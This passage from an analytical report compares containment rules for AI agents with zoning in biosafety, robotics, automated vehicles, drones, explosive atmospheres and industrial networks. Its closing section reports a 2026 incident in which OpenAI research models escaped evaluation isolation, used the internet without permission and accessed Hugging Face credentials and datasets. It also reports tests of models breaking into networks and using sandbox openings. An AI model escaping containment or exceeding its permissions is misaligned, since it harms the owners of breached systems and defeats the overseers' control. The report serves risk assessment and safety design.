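About 81% of the laboratory infections involved organisms in risk group 2, which also caused the most deaths. Far fewer people handle the more dangerous organisms, so this does not mean that stricter laboratories are safer for each worker. But serious accidents can still happen in a low tier, as they can with AI agents whose models fall below every capability threshold.

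The true number of infections is almost certainly higher than the 309 cases Blacksell and colleagues found. Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. Blacksell and colleagues relied on public sources in three languages, and 238 of their cases came from the United States. They found three infections in Canada in 22 years, whereas *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents over six years that led to infections. A newer review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), counts 712 infections between 2000 and 2024, and the three extra years it covers are unlikely to explain all of the difference.

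Canada also monitors exposures that may not make anyone ill. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 63 confirmed incidents affecting 85 people in one year. Even good accident records don't give a failure rate, because that also requires knowing how much work was done safely. A rule that relaxed requirements for laboratories based on how reliably their containment works would need figures that these reviews can't supply, and AI companies have a much shorter record to draw on.

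### Where the comparison with AI fails

A filter that traps droplets carrying influenza will also trap droplets carrying SARS, because neither virus can study the filter and look for a gap. Microbes evolve, but they don't plan. A capable AI model might find the weak point in its own containment, so lowering a risk tier because of isolation is riskier in AI than in biology.

Software also costs almost nothing to copy. Someone who steals a virus needs the skill and equipment to keep it alive and grow more of it, whereas someone who steals a model's weights mainly needs computing power to run them. An escaped virus can spread without anyone's help, but health authorities can sometimes stop it by isolating the people it has infected, as they did in Beijing. They can't contain a model's weights this way once unknown people have copies.

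Biologists also tend to know more about their hazards than AI developers do. They can often base an organism's risk group on years of records of the disease it causes, while AI developers have to judge a new model from tests that may be ambiguous. When an organism is unknown, WHO recommends treating every sample as potentially infectious. OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra before it had confirmed the model's rating.

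Another difference is that a laboratory can usually separate the procedure from the room. Growing ten litres of bacteria is the same procedure in a good building or a bad one. With an AI agent, task and environment overlap, because removing its network connection both changes the work it can do and makes its environment more restrictive. A company could describe the same restriction as a less hazardous task or as better containment, and only the first description would justify a lower tier under WHO's approach.

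Containment also reduces the usefulness of AI agents more than that of most dangerous microbes. Researchers can study Ebola and publish what they learn while the virus stays in a sealed laboratory. A billing agent has to act on the live systems to repair them, just as a modified crop has to grow in a field to feed anyone. For a company that wants to put an agent to work, the EU's rules for deliberate release are therefore a closer model than its rules for contained use. But a field trial takes at least a growing season and covers a limited area, while a company can release an agent to millions of customers in a day. If AI developers adopted the step-by-step principle, they would have to limit the speed and scale of each step themselves.

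## How robot, vehicle and drone rules depend on the surroundings

Safety rules for moving machines give more credit for controlled surroundings than biosafety rules do. A robot arm can run at full speed behind a fence, but must slow down or stop if a worker comes near. A drone operator needs much less evidence to fly over an empty test field than over a suburb. Fixed industrial plant has a system of zones, but robots, vehicles and drones resemble AI agents more closely because they act on their surroundings and some can leave their permitted area.

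### Robots with and without a fence

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts. The first covers the robot as the manufacturer supplies it. The second covers the "robot application", which includes the robot, its program, the tool on its arm, the objects it handles and the equipment around it.

The latest edition of the second part (ISO, 2025) puts more emphasis on the application, because the danger depends on the job as well as the robot. For example, handling a small, hot metal bolt can be more dangerous than handling a large box of paper tissues.

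The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", which manufacturers use for light arms designed to work near people. Under the standard, only an application can be collaborative. A light arm fitted with a blade, for example, is no longer safe to stand beside. *The way we talk about industrial robots has changed*, an article from the control equipment maker IDEC, quotes the definition of a collaborative task: a part of the robot's work during which people are in the same safeguarded space.

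If a task is not collaborative, the company has to keep people away from the moving robot. It can use a fence with a locked gate or, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025), safety scanners or light curtains that stop the robot when someone steps into its space.

If people do share the space, the robot has to work within limits. IBF Solutions, a machine safety firm, lists three methods:

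- **Hand-guided control:** a person steers the arm directly.
- **Speed and separation monitoring:** sensors track how close people are, and the robot slows down or stops before anyone can touch it.
- **Power and force limiting:** the robot may touch people, but too gently to injure them.

The separation must be large enough for the robot to stop before it touches a person. Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards the person at 1 metre per second. The sensors take 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm takes another 0.4 seconds to brake. In that half second the person covers 0.8 metres and the arm about 0.3, so they must be at least 1.1 metres apart when the sensors detect the person, plus a margin for measurement errors. If the arm moved at half the speed and braked equally hard, about 0.6 metres plus the margin would be enough.

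For robots that may touch people, ISO sets separate limits for a brief knock and for sustained pressure, such as when a robot traps a hand against a table. Its verification rules cover these limits as well as guards and sensors, so a company has to check the finished application.

All of this applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, where the people near the robot are working adults. A robot that serves customers in a shop needs different rules.

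### How exposure changes the required reliability

A gate switch that stops a robot protects people only if it works, so another standard, ISO 13849, determines how reliable it has to be. DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's accident insurers, explains that a company must define each safety function precisely, including the event that triggers it, the reaction that makes the machine safe, and the required performance level. For the gate, the event is someone opening it and the reaction is stopping the arm. Performance levels run from a, for the lowest risk, to e, for the highest.

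To find the required level, the company uses a risk graph, which is a short decision tree. Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines* describe its three questions:

- Would the injury be slight and normally reversible, or serious and normally irreversible?
- Is exposure to the hazard rare or brief, or is it frequent or long?
- Could the person avoid the harm?

The answers lead to these levels, as Certifico, a machine safety website, sets them out.

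| Injury and exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|
| Slight injury, rare or brief exposure | a | b |
| Slight injury, frequent or long exposure | b | c |
| Serious injury, rare or brief exposure | c | d |
| Serious injury, frequent or long exposure | d | e |

Suppose a robot could crush a worker's hand, but moves slowly enough that the worker could probably pull away. If a technician opens the gate once a month to clean the cell, the gate switch needs level c, which allows fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours of operation. If the company changes the production line so that a worker opens the gate every few minutes to load parts, the switch needs level d, which allows fewer than one. The requirement is stricter because the exposure has changed, even though the robot and the possible injury are the same.

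The company can't use the switch as a reason to choose a lower level. IDEC explains that the estimate assumes the control system has failed, so the company asks what would happen if someone opened the gate and the robot kept moving. The estimate also assumes that other protection, such as the fence, is properly in place. One safeguard can therefore lower the requirements for another, but not for itself. This avoids the problem in the biosafety example, where a laboratory could use the lower risk from a safety cabinet to justify removing the cabinet.

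Safety rules for robots also depend on what the robot can do. Since 2025, ISO 10218 has divided industrial robots into two classes, which IDEC says are based on mass, maximum force and maximum speed. According to IBF Solutions, robots in the weaker class usually need only level b for their controls, while nearly all others have to meet the usual higher requirements. Robot safety therefore uses both a capability tier and an assessment of the surroundings, as some of the combined AI schemes do.

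### Where an automated vehicle may drive

An automated vehicle does not operate inside a fence, so its manufacturer has to describe the conditions the vehicle can handle, called its operational design domain. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines this domain as the operating conditions for which a driving system is specifically designed, including limits on place, time of day, weather and type of road.

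The European Commission's rules cover vehicles in predefined areas, vehicles on fixed routes and automated parking. The Commission amended the rules in 2026, revising several definitions and the automated parking case.

A narrow domain makes approval easier because the authorities judge the vehicle's driving only within it. A shuttle that runs on one route in daylight does not have to show that it can drive at night. However, the vehicle must be able to recognise when conditions such as rain, snow, fog, poor light or missing lane markings put it outside its domain, and to anticipate when it is about to leave.

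When the vehicle reaches the edge of its domain, the 2022 rules require it to:

1. Warn the operator, if it has one, and signal to passengers and other road users that it is going to stop.
2. Slow to a standstill in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. From 50 km/h, that takes about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres.
3. Stay there until its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone.

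The Commission calls the stop a "minimal risk manoeuvre" and the stopped state a "minimal risk condition". Some risk remains because a stationary vehicle can still be in the way.

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The parties to the underlying agreement can still block the new regulation on approving these vehicles. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, according to a notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026).

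Under the draft UN rules, manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles in use and report safety problems to the authorities, according to *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley. Some systems rely on a person to take over when asked. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by AUTOCRYPT, a vehicle security company.

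A vehicle can also leave its domain when its owner moves it to another city. Draft UN guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), suggests that a new area may fall within the existing domain if the manufacturer has considered the conditions there. It makes an exception for areas with different driving behaviour or traffic laws, which can change even where the streets look the same to a camera.

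### One drone in two places

Drone rules assess the surroundings numerically. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is a method for deciding how much evidence an operator needs before a flight. One of its targets is fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who are not involved in the flight. The current EU version is in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. EASA adapted it from *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024) by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities.

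The operator first finds the drone's ground risk class, which depends on its size, its top speed and the number of people below. The following table shows the columns for smaller drones.

| People per square kilometre | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground area | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fewer than 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fewer than 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
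| Fewer than 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Fewer than 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Fewer than 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| More than 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside the method |

A controlled ground area contains only people involved in the flight, or nobody. The operator is responsible for keeping everyone else out, and the authority may ask the operator how it will do so.

The operator must use the highest population density anywhere under the flight area or the buffer around it. It must also use the drone's top speed, even if it plans to fly slowly, because a drone that is out of control may speed up. Capability thresholds for AI similarly depend on what a model could do rather than what its developer intends.

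The classes also handle multiplication better than the weighted score for financial agents did. Outside controlled ground, each row allows ten times as many people as the one above and adds one point, so each added point corresponds to about ten times the risk.

A drone 2.5 metres across with a top speed of 30 metres per second falls in the middle column. Its ground risk class is 1 over a closed test field and 6 over a suburb with fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre.

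The operator then combines this class with an air risk class, from a to d, which reflects the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. Suppose the air risk class is b in both places, meaning the chance is low but not negligible. The combination gives an assurance level from I to VI, which determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives in areas such as maintenance, training and design.

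| | Closed test field | Suburb |
|---|---|---|
| Ground risk class | 1 | 6 |
| Air risk class | b | b |
| Assurance level | II | V |
| Objectives the operator must meet at the highest standard | None | 15 |
| Objectives it need not demonstrate to the authority | 6 | None |
| Evidence for the drone's design | The authority may accept the designer's statement | A type certificate from EASA |

An operator can reduce the suburban requirements by making a crash less harmful. A parachute that meets the highest standard would lower the ground risk class from 6 to 4 and the assurance level from V to III. But the operator has to prove that the parachute works, and EASA must verify the design before the operator can take the full two-point reduction in ground risk class.

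The test flight must also meet a containment requirement, meant to keep the drone from leaving the area around the field. EASA considers where the drone might crash if it flew away, which for this drone extends 5.4 kilometres, the distance it could cover in three minutes at top speed. Suppose people there are mostly inside buildings the drone could not penetrate. If the area averages fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre, the test flight needs only low containment, the weakest of three grades. At an average of 20,000 people per square kilometre it needs medium containment, and a festival of 100,000 people within a kilometre of the flight area would raise that to high. The suburban flight would need only low containment in all three cases, because a drone at level V must already meet much stricter standards.

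Under the method, the crew must also respond in stages if the drone leaves its planned flight area. In the contingency zone around that area, they must bring the drone back or land it safely. If it reaches the zone's outer edge, they must start emergency procedures, such as ending the flight. A buffer beyond that edge gives the drone room to come down.

Operators could try to exploit these rules by drawing the flight area to exclude inconvenient neighbouring areas. EASA tells them not to include space they do not intend to use just to change the makeup of the surrounding area.

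### When controlled surroundings earn credit

Robots, vehicles and drones can all face lighter requirements in controlled surroundings, but only if those surroundings have a defined boundary and crossing it triggers a response that makes the machine safe. The boundary must also be reliable enough given the harm its failure could cause. Some AI agents' environments meet these conditions much better than others.

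An AI agent's operating boundary can be easier to define than a vehicle's. A vehicle's boundary may depend on the weather, and there is no exact point at which drizzle becomes rain. A company can list every file, credential and network connection in an agent's sealed container, though the list also has to include any automated pipeline the agent can trigger.

The reliability condition would stop a company from treating all sandboxes as equal. A container on a machine that also stores customer records should meet a higher standard than one on a machine that holds nothing else, just as a test field beside a city needs stronger containment. EASA also rates how well a safeguard works separately from how good the evidence for it is, and counts the lower of the two ratings. An excellent container would therefore earn little credit if the only evidence for it was the company's own assurance.

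However, one of SORA's assumptions does not carry over to AI. EASA uses the average population density outside the buffer because it assumes that a runaway drone flies in a random direction, but an AI agent redirected by an attacker may go straight to the most valuable database within reach. A company should therefore choose a container based on the outside target where an attack would do the most harm, even if everything else there is worthless. ISO 13849 has a similar limit because it deals mainly with parts that break, not with anything that looks for flaws.

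The third condition is a safe response to crossing the boundary. OpenAI's rule that research work stops automatically if a model reaches the internet is a good example. Its 35-second limit for staff to stop work is less reassuring, because the drone in the example could fly about a kilometre in that time and an agent could send a password in well under a second. The barrier therefore has to block disclosures themselves.

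Stopping isn't always safe. If a billing agent halts halfway through correcting a thousand invoices, some customers may be charged twice. The company needs to define the agent's minimal risk condition in advance. That condition might involve canceling unfinished changes, withdrawing the agent's credentials and waiting for a person to approve a restart.

The response should also cover cases where a condition that safety depends on is lost. Microsoft's repair agent shut down a virtual machine after a logging service failed partway through its safety checks. A vehicle that could no longer see the lane markings it needed would have had to stop. Something outside an AI agent should detect the problem, because an agent redirected by an attacker cannot reliably detect whether it has exceeded its limits.

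The billing agent's four placements compare as follows, on the same assumptions as before.

| Placement | Is the boundary defined? | Is it reliable enough? | Does crossing it trigger a safe response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed container | Yes | It depends on the model and on what is outside the container | Yes, if the container shuts down automatically |
| Developer's laptop | No; the agent can go wherever the developer's logins allow | There is no clear barrier to assess | No |
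| Live systems | Partly; the company lists permissions, but pipelines extend them | A barrier around the systems does not protect the records inside | Partly; alerts can stop the agent but cannot recall a leak |
| Public service | Partly; the workspace has limits, but the web does not | A moderate barrier may do, since the agent holds little of value | Partly; the operator can end a session but not undo every outside action |

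Only the container could earn much credit under the machine rules, and even then its strength would have to suit the model inside it.

The agent on the live systems is more like a robot that works beside people. A fence around both would not protect the people, so the limits have to apply to the robot's movements. For the agent, the equivalent limits would be caps on the size of each refund and the number of records it can change per minute, and a pause long enough for someone to intervene. A company could claim credit for these limits if it enforced them outside the agent and tested them on the live systems.

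## How industrial sites are divided into zones

Unlike robots and drones, chemical plants don't move, so engineers and planners can classify the places in and around them in advance. They use "zone" to mean three things: a space where flammable gas may collect, an area of land around a dangerous site, and a section of the computer network that runs a plant's machinery.

### Where a spark could cause an explosion

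Petrol vapour or flour dust can explode if it mixes with air and something ignites it. British employers must classify the areas where this could happen, according to *ATEX equipment and explosive atmospheres*, guidance from the UK's Health and Safety Executive. The classification depends on how likely an explosive mixture is and how long it would last.

HSE's *Hazardous Area Classification and Control of Ignition Sources* defines three zones for gases and vapours, as follows. The hours are a common rule of thumb, not an official limit.

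| Zone | When an explosive mixture is present | Hours per year | Minimum equipment category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All the time or for long periods | More than 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 | Probably at some point in normal operation | 10 to 1,000 | 2 |
| 2 | Rarely, and then only briefly | Fewer than 10 | 3 |

The zone determines what equipment a company may install. Electrical equipment in zone 0 generally has to be "intrinsically safe", meaning its circuits carry too little energy to ignite the gas. In zone 1, a motor can sit inside a flameproof housing strong enough to contain an explosion. Companies must control anything that could cause ignition even in zone 2, where an explosive mixture is present for at most about 0.1% of the year. According to the manufacturer Index Enclosures, a company can use equipment with more protection than the zone requires, but not less.

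Engineers choose equipment to suit the gas as well as the zone. A motor whose surface can reach 200°C is suitable for a gas that ignites at 300°C but not for one that ignites at 150°C, whatever the zone.

These zones measure how often danger is present, not how much damage an explosion would do. An empty shed and a crowded workshop could be in the same zone. If an explosion would have serious consequences, HSE suggests using better equipment or restricting what people do there, instead of drawing a larger zone. The zones also leave out catastrophic failures such as a burst tank, which need a separate study.

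A similar scheme for AI agents could classify parts of a company's systems by how often untrusted input reaches them. The billing agent's queue of fault reports would be in a strict zone, because customers write to it all day. But the scheme would not measure how much damage a redirected agent could do.

Zoning an area too strictly can tempt companies to write exceptions. HSE describes a proposal to make an aircraft hangar zone 1, although people would rarely use fuels there that were warm enough to give off flammable vapour. The floor needed regular sweeping, and it was hard to find a cleaning machine certified for zone 1. HSE advises against a standing exception for an ordinary machine and recommends a more realistic zone, with special instructions for the rare occasions when someone uses a more volatile fuel. The TrustX rubric is similarly strict, so companies using it could face the same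 temptation.

Companies may also zone too leniently to save money. Lift trucks certified for explosive atmospheres are expensive, so HSE expects many employers to argue that their storage yards don't need a zone. HSE suggests that inspectors check whether a company has arbitrarily moved a boundary to leave out places where it can't control sparks.

Zoning does not work where the ignition source is part of the job. If a pipe leaks beside a furnace, the gas will reach a flame. HSE recommends relying instead on sound pipes and on quickly detecting and shutting off any leak. Similarly, a repair agent that must restart live machines cannot be kept away from them.

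### Seveso III sorts sites by quantity

Explosive-atmosphere zones mainly protect workers, while the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012) also protects people near the site. The directive is known as Seveso III, after an Italian town affected by a chemical accident in 1976.

The directive sets two threshold quantities for each dangerous substance it covers. A site that reaches the lower threshold is a lower-tier establishment, and one that reaches the higher threshold is upper-tier. The quantities counted include substances the operator expects to have on site and those that could foreseeably form if a process went out of control.

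Operators in both tiers must notify the authorities, write a policy for preventing major accidents, and make basic information public. Upper-tier operators must also produce a safety report and an emergency plan, and help the authorities plan for an accident that affects people outside the site. Inspectors normally visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least every three years.

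The tier depends on quantity, so a site in a desert and a site beside a school are in the same tier if they hold the same amounts of the same chemicals. The directive deals with location separately, by requiring member states to maintain "appropriate safety distances" between these sites and homes, public buildings and recreational areas. Member states must also control where new sites go, how existing ones change and what anyone builds nearby. If an existing site is too close to people, the operator may have to take extra technical measures.

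The authorities may decide, based on an upper-tier site's location, that it does not need an external emergency plan. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) says the most common reason for this decision is that an accident would not affect anyone beyond the site boundary or would pose no risk to health or the environment. The site stays in the upper tier and keeps its other duties.

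This shows how a hazard tier and an assessment of location can coexist. A rule for AI agents could similarly excuse a company from a precaution that isolation makes pointless. For example, a company whose billing agent can access only fictitious customer records might not need a plan to notify customers of a leak, but it would still have to test what the model can do.

The EU had 11,059 Seveso sites in 2022, about 43% of them in the upper tier. The Commission's report gives 40 deaths in accidents from 2019 to 2022, only one of them outside a site, although its chart of major accidents shows only 24 deaths. The low number outside sites is encouraging but doesn't prove that safety distances were the reason. The directive requires authorities to test external emergency plans every three years, but by 2022 they had not done so for 21% of the plans, usually blaming the pandemic.

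### A housing estate in the UK grid

Britain has left the EU, but HSE still follows Seveso III when it advises local authorities on building near hazardous sites. It calculates the chance that a typical resident at a given distance would receive a "dangerous dose" in a year. Such a dose would severely distress everyone exposed, send some to hospital and kill about 1%.

HSE uses the results to draw three zones around the site. The chance per year at the outer edge is 10 in a million for the inner zone, 1 in a million for the middle zone and 0.3 in a million for the outer zone. HSE then rates the sensitivity of the proposed development from 1 to 4, depending on how many people would be there and how vulnerable they are.

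| Sensitivity level | Examples | Inner zone | Middle zone | Outer zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small office or factory, one or two homes | No objection | No objection | No objection |
| 2 | Up to 30 homes, a medium-sized shop | Advises against | No objection | No objection |
| 3 | More than 30 homes, a primary school | Advises against | Advises against | No objection |
| 4 | A large hospital, a football ground | Advises against | Advises against | Advises against |

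Suppose a developer wants to build 50 homes on 1.5 hectares in the middle zone. HSE puts an estate at level 3 if it has more than 30 homes or more than 40 homes per hectare. This estate would have only about 33 homes per hectare, but it has more than 30 homes, so it is at level 3 and HSE advises against it. HSE would not object to the same estate in the outer zone, or to 30 homes at the same density in the middle zone.

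The risk to each resident is the same whether the estate has 30 homes or 50, but a single accident could hurt more people on the larger estate. If the estate of 50 homes had 120 residents, each with a 5 in a million chance of a dangerous dose, the expected number harmed would be 0.0006 per year. That number is small, but one accident could harm most of the 120 at once, so HSE gives extra weight to accidents with many casualties.

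The developer might try to avoid the limit by submitting two applications for 25 homes each. Each application would be at level 2 and would draw no objection under the grid. HSE's online tool cannot take account of earlier applications, so government guidance warns planners to watch for large developments split across several applications.

HSE assumes that a site holds the most it is allowed to store, even if it usually holds less, because the operator could bring in the rest at any time. An equivalent rule for AI agents would count every permission an agent has, including those it never uses. HSE also doesn't accept that a new building is safe enough just because older ones are closer to the site, and it applies the same standards when planning permission is temporary.

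The grid partly reflects safeguards. HSE considers the risk that remains after the operator has taken all reasonably practicable precautions, and it may reconsider its advice if a stretch of pipeline has thicker walls. Precautions at a site can therefore affect what people may build nearby, although they don't lower the site's Seveso tier.

HSE also made the grid stricter after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. It added a zone extending 150 metres around large petrol stores, where it advises against even ordinary workplaces (*Land use planning advice around large scale petrol storage sites*).

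The local authority, not HSE, decides whether to grant planning permission, and it may put the need for housing first. In England and Wales, HSE can ask the government to take over the decision if it thinks the risk is high enough, but it rarely does. The courts have held that local authorities should give great weight to advice from bodies such as HSE.

### How West, Texas, grew towards its fertiliser store

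On 17 April 2013, a fire at the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas, set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate fertiliser. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), the explosion also destroyed about 150 homes.

The explosion happened just before 8 p.m., about 140 metres from an apartment complex, 170 metres from an intermediate school and 190 metres from a nursing home. The Board says that many more children and adults could have been hurt if it had happened during school hours.

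When the company opened in 1962, its site was surrounded mostly by open fields, and the city had no zoning rules. Over the following decades, the city expanded towards it. The nursing home was there by 1972, and houses, parks, schools and apartments also went up nearby.

When West adopted zoning rules, it exempted existing businesses, and the fertiliser store was outside the city limits anyway. The city therefore never had to consider the risk of building closer to the store. The Board found that having buildings so close to it made the consequences for the community worse.

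The Environmental Protection Agency's accident rules covered the company's ammonia tanks but not its ammonium nitrate, so employees and emergency responders were more aware of the danger from ammonia than of the danger from the substance that exploded. Federal distance rules did not cover the ammonium nitrate either, because regulators did not classify this grade as an explosive or hazardous material.

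The company also had little financial reason to prevent harm to its neighbours. It had $1 million of insurance, while the Board estimates insurance-related losses at about $230 million, so most of the cost fell on other people.

The Board contrasts West, Texas, with Western Australia, where a store of more than 10 tonnes must be at least 240 metres from homes. The apartment complex and the nursing home in West were both closer than that. If a store is too close, the Western Australian government can limit how much it holds. A similar rule would be useful for AI agents. A company that cannot keep an agent away from customer records could use a less capable model or give the agent fewer credentials.

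A rule on distance would have mattered in West even if the EU's tiers had applied there, because the store was small and might have fallen below the Seveso quantity thresholds.

The danger from the fertiliser store could grow without any change to the store itself. An agent's container can likewise become more dangerous if someone later puts customer records on the same machine. The agent can also gain permissions one at a time, each of which looks harmless. Either change makes an assessment done when the agent was installed out of date.

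In October 2015, more than two years after the explosion in Texas had shown the danger, 83% of the state's 40 stores of this fertiliser were still within a quarter of a mile of a home. The Texas Tribune (2016) reported that the Board can investigate accidents but has no power to enforce changes. HSE at least has a legal right to give advice before anyone builds. Keeping people and hazards apart for decades requires someone with the power to refuse new buildings or permissions.

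### Networks divided by attacker

Unlike a gas leak, someone attacking a computer network can look for its weakest point. The standards for industrial computer networks therefore divide them according to the kind of attacker each part should be able to resist.

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for the security of computers that control industrial equipment, such as the valves and pumps in a chemical plant. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020) requires a company to define the system it wants to protect, then divide it into zones, which group equipment based on risk, and conduits, which carry communication between zones. The company then assesses the risk for each zone and conduit, sets a target security level for each, and documents the requirements.

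For example, a plant might put its valve controllers in one zone and its office computers in another. A conduit between them could let temperature readings out to the office but block commands going the other way.

The four security levels are defined by the attacker, as in this summary from Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard*.

| Level | Whom it should resist | Skills | Motivation | Resources |
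|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who makes a mistake | No attack skills | None; the violation is accidental | One person |
| 2 | An ordinary hacker or cybercriminal | General | Low | One person with simple methods |
| 3 | Activist hackers or terrorists | Specific to industrial systems | Moderate | A group with sophisticated methods |
| 4 | A state | Specific to industrial systems | High | Teams from several disciplines running a long campaign |

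The security level of a zone or conduit determines which components a company can use there, according to PLCnext's *Security levels*, a guide from a maker of industrial controls. Zones for explosive atmospheres similarly restrict which motors it can use.

However, a component's rating doesn't guarantee that the finished system will reach that level. OT Academy's training guide *Complete Standard Coverage* distinguishes the target level, the level a component is capable of, and the level the finished system achieves. The achieved level must be at least as high as the target. A firewall capable of level 3 would not achieve it if someone left the factory password in place.

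Of the three kinds of zoning, this is the closest to what AI agents need, because it is designed for boundaries that something may deliberately test. The main difference is that the standard mostly addresses people trying to get in, while an agent might try to get out.

The levels could still serve as a rough guide to how strong the agent's container should be. If the billing agent runs on a weak model and reads only trusted text, the main danger is a mistake, so level 1 might be enough. If customers can send it fault reports, an ordinary hacker could try to redirect it, which suggests level 2. A model like Astra has skills closer to those of level 4 attackers, and thousands of copies working together could also match the resources of a large team.

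Used this way, the standard combines capability and environment without adding up points. The model's capabilities help set the target level, and the company has to show that the environment achieves it. A weak model could pass in a modestly secure environment, and a powerful model could pass in a very secure one. The target would also depend on what each conduit connects to. A connection to the customer database would need more protection than one to a list of public holidays.

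The levels fit AI agents imperfectly because they assume that skill, motivation and resources rise together. This is reasonable for human attackers, because a state usually has more of all three than a lone hacker. But an AI model could have a state's skills and no motivation to attack unless an attacker redirects it or it turns out to be misaligned. A cautious company would therefore base the target on the model's skills, assume that the motivation could appear later, and reassess the target whenever it changed the model.

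## Whether isolation holds as models grow more capable

An industrial network's target security level depends on how skilled an attacker it should resist, and AI models can become much more skilled within months. A rule that lowers an agent's risk tier because it runs in a container therefore needs evidence that the container will contain the model. The best-documented containment failure so far happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

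### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation escaped their isolation and reached outside systems, including Hugging Face's. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model not intended for release and comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The known damage was limited. Hugging Face found that the intruder had accessed several credentials and some internal datasets.

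| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | Staff open a security incident after an outage; they make repairs and the tests resume |
| 11 July | The models gain access to Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
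| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The alert came more than seven weeks after the first signs and eight days after the models got into Hugging Face. The leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know the significance of what the other team had seen in May. The person who sets a model's tier can respond to a breach only after learning of it. If isolation had lowered these models' tier, OpenAI would have kept the lower tier throughout June, even though some of its staff had already seen the isolation fail.

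OpenAI also ran these tests without many of the safeguards it uses in its products, because it wanted to find out everything the models could do. Those safeguards include a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before any request), classifiers that screen for dangerous activity, and automated review of an agent's actions.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting the same benchmark. Adding ChatGPT's production software and system prompt could cut the rate more than 100-fold. The model's weights were the same either way, so a capability threshold would miss the difference, as would a rule based only on the container. However, the figure applies to one benchmark, and OpenAI designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong.

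The evaluations also lacked the automated monitoring that OpenAI already used to read the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. A day would have been plenty of time to stop the tests. However, OpenAI had studied this incident when it improved its monitors, so they may be worse at recognising a different one. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody stopped the work after the signs in May.

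The choice of tasks added to the danger. The benchmark had 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up on these tasks and tried riskier approaches as they kept working. It now trains models to recognise a broken or impossible task and stop. In the WHO's terms, this training makes the work less hazardous before anyone adds containment.

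### Ability to break in and willingness to go outside

Three things have to happen before an escape does harm. The model has to try to get out, the attempt has to succeed, and nobody stops the model in time. The probability is therefore:

chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds × chance that nobody stops it in time

OpenAI's production setup would have made attempts less likely, and monitoring would have made it more likely that someone stopped them. Two tests from late 2026 help estimate the other factors in the risk. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether models could break into a well-protected network. Anthropic tested whether its models would use an opening in a sandbox without being told to.

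AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results of the first test, and Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covers Anthropic's.

| | AISI, December 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Take over a simulated company network | Do routine work in a deliberately weakened sandbox |
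| Older model | GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded | Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside in 39% of scenarios |
| Newer model | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run | Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% |
| What made it easier for the model | No active defenders, safeguards off, and extra starting access because of a setup error | A known weakness in the sandbox, and something useful outside it |

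AISI's Zero Energy network had no deliberately planted way in, and its design had undergone a security review, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model able to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the new test to hold "for a lot longer".

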